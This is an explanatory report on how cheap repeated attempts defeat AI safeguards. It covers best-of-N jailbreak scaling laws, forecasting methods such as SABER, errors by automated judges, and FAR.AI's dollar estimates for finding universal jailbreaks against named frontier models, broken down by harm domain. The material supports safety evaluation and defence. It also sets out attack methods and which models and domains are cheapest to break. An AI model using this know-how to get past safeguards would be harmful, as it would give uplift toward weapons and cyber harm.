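# Cheap repeated attacks on AI safeguards: matching protection to attackers from individuals to states

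## Why does the price of an attack matter?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer the public large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code on request. The most capable, called frontier models, contain enough knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security to help someone who is planning serious harm. Uplift is how much a model raises that person's chance of causing harm, compared with the other means available. Nobody can measure uplift directly, but some studies measure part of it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, compares people without a scientific background who wrote plans for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet.

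A feasible plan is far from a weapon, but developers would still rather not provide that help, so they put safeguards around their models. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from helping with serious harm. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. A classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Other safeguards apply to the customer. The developer can ban an account, ask for proof of identity, or use trusted access, which means releasing a less restricted model only to vetted users. Most of these safeguards work only while the developer hosts the model. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, a user can disable the classifiers and cheaply remove the trained refusals.

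A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks work on one question but fail on the next. A universal jailbreak can be reused and works on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies use different thresholds. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. AISI's testers keep working on a jailbreak until the model's answers are about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

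AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the time of its report, but the effort required varied widely. Of two models released six months apart, one took an expert 10 minutes using a trick that was already public, while the other took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. In spring 2026, AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that no tester had yet found one for its new Claude Fable 5, but that somebody probably would in time, and that perfect resistance is probably out of reach for every developer today. The US government had already restricted Fable 5 within days of its release because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6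 Release*.

If every safeguard can be broken, asking whether one is breakable doesn't distinguish between products. A safeguard that takes ten minutes to break and one that takes seven hours both fail that test, but they keep out different people. AISI expects that a novice, an individual with little relevant training and a small budget, would need far longer than its experts did.

### Asking again

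Part of the weakness comes from how a model produces text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word fragment and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely fragments. At zero, the model always takes the most likely one. At higher settings, it can refuse a request and then answer the same request when it is sent again.

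*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often this happens. Four small open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each received 876 harmful requests 20 times, at four temperatures and with five random seeds. Another model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests drew replies in more than one category. The models were less consistent at higher temperatures. At temperature 0, 5 to 12% of requests drew mixed replies, compared with 13 to 24% at 1.0.

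These figures overstate what an attacker gains from plain repetition, because a change from refusal to partial answer counts as a flip and some flips are errors by the judging model. Replies also vary most on requests whose harm is debatable. Larsen calls a request unstable when fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agree. By that definition, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Somebody who repeats a plainly dangerous request word for word will usually get the same refusal.

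But an attacker can also change the wording. A sampling-based attack makes many varied attempts and keeps whichever succeeds. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reported that such an attack worked on leading commercial models and succeeded more often as the number of attempts grew. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers within a stated number of attempts. Because attempts cost money, the same data also give a cost curve, which relates an attacker's spending to the chance of success. A safeguard that blocks 99 in 100 attempts will stop most people who try once, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone whose software makes a thousand attempts overnight.

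### The work factor

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that the cost of getting around a protection should be compared with the resources of a potential attacker. They credited this principle to analysts of physical security. That cost is usually called the work factor.

Whether a password is strong enough depends on who is trying to guess it. Saltzer and Schroeder used the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A person typing one guess every ten seconds would need about 53 days to try them all. A computer trying a million a second, which they thought plausible for industrial espionage or military work, would need less than half a second.

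Saltzer and Schroeder also thought the principle fitted computers imperfectly. Many protections can't be broken by trying combinations one by one. The attacker has to search for a mistake in the implementation or wait for hardware to fail, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long that takes.

The cost of an attack is easiest to calculate for encryption. A key is a string of bits, and if the cipher has no hidden weakness, an attacker without the key can only try possible keys one after another. In January 1996, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues calculated what that search would cost attackers with different budgets in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*. The two most important key lengths at the time were 40 bits, the general limit for mass-market software under US export rules, and 56 bits, the length used by the government's own Data Encryption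 Standard (DES). The table gives the average time to find one key with the fastest hardware that Blaze and colleagues priced for each budget.

| Attacker | Budget | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lone hacker | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
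| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

A 56-bit key therefore gave 38 years of protection or 12 seconds, depending on the opponent. For a given type of chip, the speed of an attack is proportional to the money spent, because twice the hardware finds the key in half the time.

Actual attacks roughly matched the table's estimates. Two French graduate students had already recovered a 40-bit key in a few days, at no cost, on idle university computers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The search was lucky because it found the key after covering only about a quarter of the possibilities, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. An average search at that speed would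 have taken between four and five days. For 56-bit keys and a slightly larger budget, Blaze and colleagues had estimated 3 hours with custom chips and 19 days with off-the-shelf ones, so the machine's speed was within their range.

### What encryption has and AI safeguards lack

The last column of the table is the most useful. The intelligence agency has 750,000 times the hacker's budget, but 25 extra bits of key length are enough to offset that advantage. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, and with it the attacker's work, yet encrypting with a 128-bit key takes the defender little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one.

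Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 90 bits for new systems, to allow for twenty years of faster computers. If one extends their arithmetic, the agency's 12-second attack would take about 6,500 years at 90 bits and 1.8 quadrillion years at 128, on 1995 hardware. A single key length can therefore make the attack unaffordable for every attacker on the list. Blaze and colleagues concluded that there was rarely any need to tailor the strength of encryption to the sensitivity of the information, and that it was simplest to use strong encryption for everything.

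A defender in that position does not need to know who the attackers are. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, from 1999, starts by acknowledging that an organisation's attackers are very difficult to identify and that their power is even harder to gauge. It therefore leaves them out of the calculation. It takes the effort of breaking DES as an adequate margin for commercial use up to 1982 and projects that margin forward. This approach is sensible when extra margin costs almost nothing.

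Nobody has found a setting for AI safeguards comparable to key length. The closest is probably the strictness of a classifier, but a stricter classifier also blocks more harmless requests. In a 2026 account of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made the band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so the classifiers sometimes stop people who are debugging a program or patching a server. A classifier has to judge what a request is for, which is harder than checking whether a key is right, as a cipher does. In computer security, a professional tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing. They differ in who is doing the work and under what authority, which the text of a request may not reveal.

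Developers can also make attacks harder in other ways. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models, to find gaps before attackers did. AISI's expert took 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards and seven hours to break another's, about 40 times as long, and AISI credits progress of this kind to added layers of defence. This is a real gain, but a 40-fold increase is equivalent to adding a little over five bits to a key. In the cryptographers' table, protecting against an intelligence agency takes 25 more bits than protecting against a hacker.

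The prices themselves are also softer than those for encryption. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in July 2026 what an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak in each of four frontier models. The answers ran from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where the search found none. The work factor of a cipher without shortcuts holds for anyone who attacks it. FAR.AI's figures hold for FAR.AI's toolkit in the hands of a low-effort attacker, and for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. So $58 is best read as a ceiling on the price of breaking Grok 4.5, and the $14,000 as the point up to which one method had failed. Saltzer and Schroeder's doubt applies here in full, because a jailbreak is closer to a search for a mistake than to a run through a list of keys.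 (Blaze and colleagues knew that ciphers can have mistakes in them too. They called their own assumption of no shortcuts "rash" and noted that many cryptographers would at least double the key length to be safe, a precaution that is cheap for them.)

Developers usually don't publish even a rough price for an attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes the model as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't give the cost of breaking either model, so readers can't compare the improvement with any attacker's budget. FAR.AI's $14,000 is slightly more than the budget of the small business in the 1996 table. The true price for the two strongest models may be far higher, but nobody has shown that a large company couldn't afford it, let alone a government.

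People who protect AI models have to ask who is attacking, a question cryptographers could leave aside. An actor tier is a class of attackers with similar money, people, skill, time and access. Tiers run from novices through criminal groups to state programmes, which are government efforts with specialist staff, large budgets and legal cover. The ranking is only approximate because motivation can substitute for funding, as *Schneier on Security* points out.

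Attackers who spend more on defeating an AI safeguard have a better chance of success, whether they are individuals or states. Encryption is different because a defender can pick a key length that defeats all of them. Each step that makes an attack on an AI safeguard more expensive also costs the developer money or turns away legitimate users, so the developer has to decide how much protection to provide even though there is no budget at which attacks stop working.

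## How does success grow with the number of attempts?

In 2024, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reported that 10,000 varied attempts per request drew harmful answers from GPT-4o on 89% of requests and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78%. Newer models have since replaced both, but researchers still use the data to study how success grows with the number of attempts. A developer can easily run a test with 100 attempts per request, but needs to know whether the results predict how often an attacker would succeed with 10,000.

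### One request

Suppose each attempt at a single harmful request gets an answer with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two both fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and N all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker's chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of success with 100 attempts and more than 99.99% with 1,000. The chance of failure falls exponentially, halving with every 69 further attempts. As a rule of thumb, 1/p attempts give a 63% chance of success, and five times as many make success almost certain. A developer who makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed therefore forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

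### Many requests

The attack success rate is an average over a set of requests, and it grows differently from the chance of success on a single request. In the Best-of-N data, the failure rate approximately followed a power law, so multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor divided the failure rate by a fixed factor. (Strictly, the power law was in the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once success is high.) The failure rate therefore fell far more slowly than exponentially, which is odd if each request follows the formula above.

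In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the attempts on seven models and 159 requests and found that the failure rate for each individual request did fall exponentially. The average falls more slowly because the requests differ in difficulty. Attacks on the easy requests succeed early, and after that the average depends on the hard ones, where the chance of success per attempt may be one in a thousand or one in a million.

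They also connected the two facts by proving that, for large N, the average failure rate falls as N^−b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The exponent b therefore measures how rare very hard requests are. When b is small, many requests have a p close to zero, and the average failure rate falls slowly.

A worked example makes the difference visible. The Beta distribution is a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters: α sets how many requests have a p near zero, and β sets how quickly high values of p become rare. Take α = 0.5 and β = 10. The average p is then 4.8%, half of the requests have a p below 2.3%, and 11% have a p below one in a thousand. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the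 exact failure rate after N attempts:

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. For large N the expression is close to a constant times N^−α, which in this example is 3.12/√N. The table compares this example with a set of requests that all have p = 4.8%.

| Attempts per request | Success if all requests are equally hard | Success if p follows Beta(0.5, 10) | In the Beta case, average chance that the next attempt works on a request that has held so far |
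| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 39% | 30% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 70% | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 90% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 97% | 0.005% |

Both sets look identical to a tester who tries each request once. After 100 attempts, one has almost no requests left and the other still has 30%. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts then cuts failure from 29.8% to 3.1%, about tenfold for a hundredfold increase in attempts, because failure falls roughly with the square root of the number of attempts. Progress slows because the requests that still fail after 10,000 attempts are mostly those with a p below about one in 10,000 (last column), not because any request has become harder.

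The Beta curve describes a set of requests, but an attacker usually wants one particular answer, which has a single chance p of success per attempt. If p is 5%, 100 attempts are nearly always enough, and continuing to 10,000 adds almost nothing. If p is one in 10,000, 100 attempts give a 1% chance of success and 10,000 give 63%. Neither attacker's chance rises from 70% to 97% as the curve does. The curve is useful to an attacker only as a guess about a request whose difficulty is still unknown.

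The average also doesn't show which requests still fail. The remaining 3% could plausibly be the most dangerous questions in the set, since Larsen found that models refuse plainly dangerous requests more consistently than debatable ones. A 97% success rate on a mixed benchmark would then overstate an attacker's success on the most dangerous questions.

For somebody who needs several answers, a larger budget can matter much more than the average suggests. Suppose a plan requires answers to ten requests drawn at random from the Beta set, and the attacker has to break each one separately. With 100 attempts on each, the chance of getting all ten is about 3%. With 10,000 it is about 73%. (A universal jailbreak would change this calculation, because one success would open most of the other requests too.)

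### Forecasting from a small test

Measuring success at 10,000 attempts is slow and expensive, so testers would like to extrapolate from smaller tests. The obvious method, estimating p for each request from a small test and putting the estimates into 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives wrong forecasts for hard requests. If a request yields no success in 100 attempts, the method sets its p to zero and predicts that no number of attempts will succeed. In the Beta example, this would happen to 30% of requests, so the forecast would never exceed about 70%, while the true figure at 1,000 attempts is 90%.

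Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, avoids this problem by fitting a Beta distribution for p to the number of successes on each request. A request with no success then counts as evidence that p is low, without fixing it at zero. The version they found most accurate predicts the failure rate at N attempts by multiplying the rate measured at n attempts by (n/N)^α. In the example, that gives 29.8% × (100/1,000)^0.5 = 9.4%, close to the exact 9.8%.

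SABER was tested on the same 159 requests in twelve combinations of two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B), three kinds of attack and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one typical case, the true success rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the obvious method predicted 77.2%.

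This is a large improvement for very little work, and it makes small tests much more informative. However, SABER's forecasts tended to be too low, with nine of the twelve below the true rate, one matching it and two above. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, power laws fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted text results at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 points. Those predictions were also consistently too low for models where success ended up high.

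Feng and colleagues also turned the question round and estimated how many attempts an attacker needs for 95% success. With 200 attempts per request as data, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Those are decent estimates, but they hardly reach beyond the test itself. Longer forecasts are much more sensitive. By their formula the required number of attempts contains the power 1/α, so a small error in α becomes a large error in the attacker's budget. (They remark that risk grows quickly when α is small. Their own formula implies the opposite.)

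Testing each request only once can also rank attacks in the wrong order. In their data, one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. By 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the other, according to one of the judges.

### Does the exponent stay the same?

SABER assumes that α is constant, so every tenfold increase in attempts cuts the chance of failure by the same factor. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested this assumption over a longer range and rejected it. The main experiments made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful prompts, against two open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

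On the larger model, the exponent rose steadily with the number of attempts, from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.63 at 300, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. Making ten times as many attempts cuts failure roughly in half when the exponent is 0.33, and by a factor of nearly eight when it is 0.89. A stricter judge gave lower exponents, but they rose in the same way, from 0.13 to 0.65. Biroli saw no sign that the increase was levelling off.

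Biroli explains the drift with a different distribution of difficulty. If the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, extremely hard requests are rarer than under any Beta distribution, and the failure rate falls slowly at first and faster later. If 30% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts, a constant exponent of 0.49 would leave 5.7% unbroken after 3,000, while the exponents Biroli measured would leave about 3%.

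Biroli also compared the methods' forecasts by fitting each method to data on 100 variants of each prompt, with 300 replies per variant, and extrapolating to 10,000 variants with one reply each. The fits used 30,000 replies per prompt, far more than the 100 attempts in SABER's own test. His model's estimate of the surviving share was off by a factor of about 1.2 on average for both Qwen models. The Beta fit of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of about 1.6 for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger. A plain power law did worse in some cases, with errors of up to a factor of 20. For forecasts of a few hundred attempts on the smaller model, choosing Biroli's method over the Beta fit made no difference.

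In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) find that when an attack is weak, the chance that all k attempts fail follows a power law, k^−ν. When the attack is strong compared with the model's safety training, that chance falls faster, as k^−ν × e^−μk, where μ is the rate of the additional exponential decline. The exponential part appears if even the safest request has some minimum chance of an unsafe answer. A strong attack creates this minimum, but under a weak attack some requests remain almost perfectly safe, so μ is zero.

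Even a tiny minimum chance of success per attempt has a large effect over many attempts. Suppose each attempt in the Beta example had an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of success, whatever the request. At 100 attempts, the failure rate would be 27% instead of 30%, a difference of four or five requests in a set of 159, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. At 1,000 attempts, it would be 3.6% instead of 9.8%, and at 10,000, less than two in a million instead of 3.1%.

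Halder and colleagues saw the exponential decline on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. On a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the decline stayed close to a power law under attack. The crossover may therefore mainly affect weakly protected models, although two models are weak evidence for that.

Biroli doubts that the crossover is a property of the model. Any benchmark has a finite number of requests, and one of them is the hardest. Once the attacker has made enough attempts to break all the others, the average failure rate depends only on that last request, and the failure rate for a single request always declines exponentially. Biroli checked this with random subsets of the 400 prompts and found that the exponential decline set in later for subsets with more prompts. If the minimum chance of success were a property of the model, adding prompts should not keep delaying the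 crossover.

This is a good argument for the models and attacks that Biroli tested, but it doesn't settle the question for the stronger attacks in Halder and colleagues' work. Biroli's theory covers attempts drawn independently from the same source and excludes attacks that improve step by step. Both explanations also predict that a stronger attack makes the crossover come earlier, because it raises p on the hardest request. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiment with several times as many requests would help distinguish the two explanations.

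The disagreement matters little for forecasts up to about ten times the tested budget, where SABER's error was under two points, but it matters a great deal at a hundred times. If the exponent is constant, the safeguard still blocks many requests, even from a rich attacker. If the exponent drifts upward, the safeguard blocks fewer, and a power law fitted to a small test overstates the protection. If there is a minimum chance of success, a small test gives almost no warning of how quickly the remaining protection disappears. A cautious developer should therefore treat a constant-exponent forecast as the optimistic case.

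Some requests may have a p of exactly zero for a given attack, in which case the success rate levels off below 100% however many attempts the attacker makes. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, from March 2026, fits a curve that levels off, though it measures the attacker's computing resources rather than attempts. Data on attempts can't distinguish a p of zero from a very small one. When Biroli required two judges to agree on a success, 39 of the 400 prompts produced none in 10,000 attempts on the smaller model, and 43 produced none on the larger. These prompts may be impossible to break by this method, or they may need 100,000 attempts.

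None of these exponents transfers directly to a current frontier model. Biroli's models have at most 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments relied on access to model internals, which customers of a hosted service don't have. The exponent also depends on which requests are tested. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to tidy patterns. In the Best-of-N data, Llama 3 8B showed no power law because the attack succeeded on every request within the attempt budget, leaving no hard ones to slow the average.

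### When attempts are not independent

All of these derivations assume independent attempts, but real attackers' attempts often aren't independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, points out that near-duplicates, fresh variants and attempts that adapt to earlier replies produce different curves. Near-duplicates tend to fail together. If 100 attempts amount to ten groups of ten that always share the same outcome, the attacker effectively has ten attempts, and success in the Beta example is 30% instead of 70%. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because p rises between attempts. A developer who notices the failed attempts and bans the account reduces the number of attempts.

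Even the data behind the curves don't fully meet the assumption that attempts are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues note in an appendix that the Best-of-N attempts came in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, so calling them independent was "not fully correct". Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a worse problem in *Depth, Not Breadth*. Because of a fault in their own software, the 100 attempts recorded in one arm of their experiment were effectively one attempt repeated 100 times, and they had to rerun the whole experiment. Nobody could have spotted the error by reading the replies, since each one looked genuine.

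### When the judge is wrong

Nobody can read millions of replies, so researchers use automated judges to decide which attempts succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the result depends on the judge. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open-weight model, without any jailbreak. When they asked once, none of their three judges marked any request as successful. Then they asked for 100 answers to each request, keeping the wording the same and using the software's default temperature.

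The measured success rate was now 100% with a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a stricter judge that also scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some of the replies that the simplest judge had counted as successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. Repeated asking did have a real effect, but the hand check confirmed less than half of the successes that the simplest judge counted.

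A judge's chance of raising at least one false alarm grows with the number of attempts by the same formula as an attacker's chance of success, so a judge that seems excellent on single replies can be useless for measuring success over many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 attempts, so an attack that never works would have a measured success rate of 39.5%. At 10,000 attempts, the measured rate would be 63% even with a judge that is wrong only once in 10,000 replies.

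Biroli labelled 500 replies from the smaller Qwen model by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the replies that his main judge had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. On the 20 hardest prompts, only two of the 97 replies that the main judge alone had flagged were harmful. Those prompts determine the results at large budgets, so the main judge's curve for this model largely measures false alarms at those budgets. The exponent also rises with the stricter judge, which is better evidence that the rise is real.

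Hand-checking only partly solves this problem. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* had human reviewers check every reply that its automated judge flagged, so its headline figures exclude the judge's false alarms. But each false alarm had already stopped the attack on that request, and further attempts might have succeeded. For a few models, the success rate levelled off as a result, which the paper attributes to the review rather than the safeguards. The reviewers counted any relevant information as a success, even if incomplete, though they found most of the successful answers comprehensive.

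The standard for counting an answer as a success can change the result as much as the number of attempts does. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on each of three defended models and counted 67, 22 and 15 successes after 100 attempts. When they counted only answers with specific, usable details, the numbers fell to 24, 8 and 1.

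## What does it cost to break a frontier model's safeguards?

The success rate of an attack and the cost of each attempt can be used to estimate the price of breaking a model's safeguards. FAR.AI did this for four frontier models in July 2026 and put the price of a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5. The full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), explains the figure.

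The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, public code and online communities, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,500 combinations, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 put together by one experienced tester. The harmful requests came from five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Half were technical questions with no stated motive and half were openly malicious.

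Running every candidate jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested in three rounds. A candidate had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. Any candidate that passed the last round counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even though FAR.AI screened those two at a lower reasoning setting, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak. Finding each universal candidate cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, so the whole random search cost roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Since the first round alone took 40,000 attempts per model, one attempt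 cost at most about 9 cents against Grok and 13 cents against Gemini.

Repeating a request rarely got an answer. FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak. Grok answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. All 17 were technical questions with no stated motive, which fits Larsen's finding that models refuse plainly dangerous requests more consistently.

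A jailbreak of Grok that works in at least one of the five domains FAR.AI tested costs $58 on average. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested", but the full results don't support that. No candidate was universal in biology against Grok 4.5, and the jailbreaks from the random search tended to work in only one domain.

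### The expected cost to one attacker

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, but wants to be sure that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a single attacker should expect to spend before finding the first one in a given domain:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The number of candidates an attacker tries depends on what share of the pool works. If 2% do, the attacker tries 50 on average. The number of attempts per candidate depends on how much evidence the attacker wants. For example, it takes 103 attempts to distinguish a candidate that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of recognising the stronger.

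In the estimate, a careful attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Only candidates that pass get the remaining 95 attempts. If one in ten passes, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, compared with 103 for a full test. At an invented price of ten cents per attempt, the expected cost for 50 candidates is $0.10 × 50 × 17.5 = $87.50, compared with $515 if the attacker tests all of them in full.

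The published cost estimates include one more factor, which raises them when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks. That is reasonable as a judgement about the model, since one patch might stop all ten versions. But the similarity makes no difference to an attacker who draws at random from the same pool and is as likely to hit a near-copy as an original, so the estimates are probably too high for that attacker.

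| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

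The ranking of the models by cost is much more reliable than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the first screen between one and 30 requests, the median across domains ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok and from $285 to $979 for Gemini, but Grok was always cheaper to break. Grok's weakest domain also depends on which of FAR.AI's two measures is used. Cyber is the weakest by the simple average, at $24, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok failed.

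The cost is given as "over $14,200" because the search found no universal jailbreak. A thousand failures don't prove that no candidate works. If three in every thousand worked, a search of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05. Timm and colleagues treat three in a thousand as the highest plausible share and calculate what a search would cost at that rate. If a universal jailbreak can be found this way at all, they are 95% confident that finding one would cost at least $14,200. This is best read as a lower limit on the average cost, since a lucky attacker could succeed early.

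The bound is also the same for all four models, although under the formula it should depend on each model's price per attempt. It mostly reflects how far FAR.AI searched, so readers can't use it to tell whether Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The biology results are the most encouraging in the table, because even the two weak models withstood those attacks. One likely reason is that requests are screened before they reach the model. When FAR.AI sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, Grok's service blocked more than 80% at that stage and Gemini's blocked at least 97%. Gemini's service blocked no cyber or explosives requests at the same stage. But early screening can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every chemical attack even though its service blocked at most 3% of the chemical requests before they reached the model.

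All these prices date from July. The security vendor F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which rank models by resistance to common attacks, put the newer Grok 4.7 third, above Claude Fable 5.1. Grok's safeguards may have improved, or the two tests may measure different things.

### What skill buys

Of the 500 candidate jailbreaks that the experienced tester put together, 385 were universal in at least one domain against Grok and 231 against Gemini. The random search tried 1,000 candidates and found 63 and 18. The tester therefore needed about 1.3 candidates per success against Grok and 2.2 against Gemini, compared with about 16 and 56 for the random search. The tester's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

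The expert doesn't seem to have found new kinds of weakness. The expert's candidates did better than random ones where the random ones already did well, and the two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and domain. The advantage came largely from leaving out techniques that don't help. Neither the random candidates nor the expert's found anything against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

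Random search is so cheap on Grok and Gemini that skill saves an attacker who already has the toolkit at most a few hundred dollars. Skilled or not, the attacker needs about a hundred attempts to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable.

Skill probably matters more to people who work by hand. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on public competitions in which volunteers try to break AI models for prizes. In one set of results covering 26 models, 1,179 of 4,508 participants succeeded at least once, and they produced 157,308 breaks, an average of 133 each. Overall, 2.8% of messages led to a break. If everyone had that same chance with each message, someone who sent 160 messages would have only a 1% chance of failing every time. Some of the unsuccessful participants may have given up after a few messages, so the figures mix skill with persistence.

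### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI's dollar figures cover what the developer charges for using the model but not the cost of building the toolkit. FAR.AI says anyone can find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks online in about fifteen minutes. But its team rewrote most of the techniques, because developers patch exact prompts that circulate widely. A novice would also have to do this rewriting, which the figures don't include.

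The automated judges' errors have the opposite effect. In a sample of 600 replies, the judges missed 24% of the successes that human reviewers confirmed, so the toolkit probably found more universal jailbreaks than FAR.AI counted. They checked only whether answers were relevant and specific enough to act on. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the figures are the cost of getting an answer that may be wrong.

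The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left them out because running them at this scale would have been too expensive, but they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The tests therefore show only that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist fixed attacks, which is easier than resisting adaptive ones.

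### Measuring in expert hours

AISI measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak and excludes the cost of using the model, which is almost the reverse of FAR.AI's approach.

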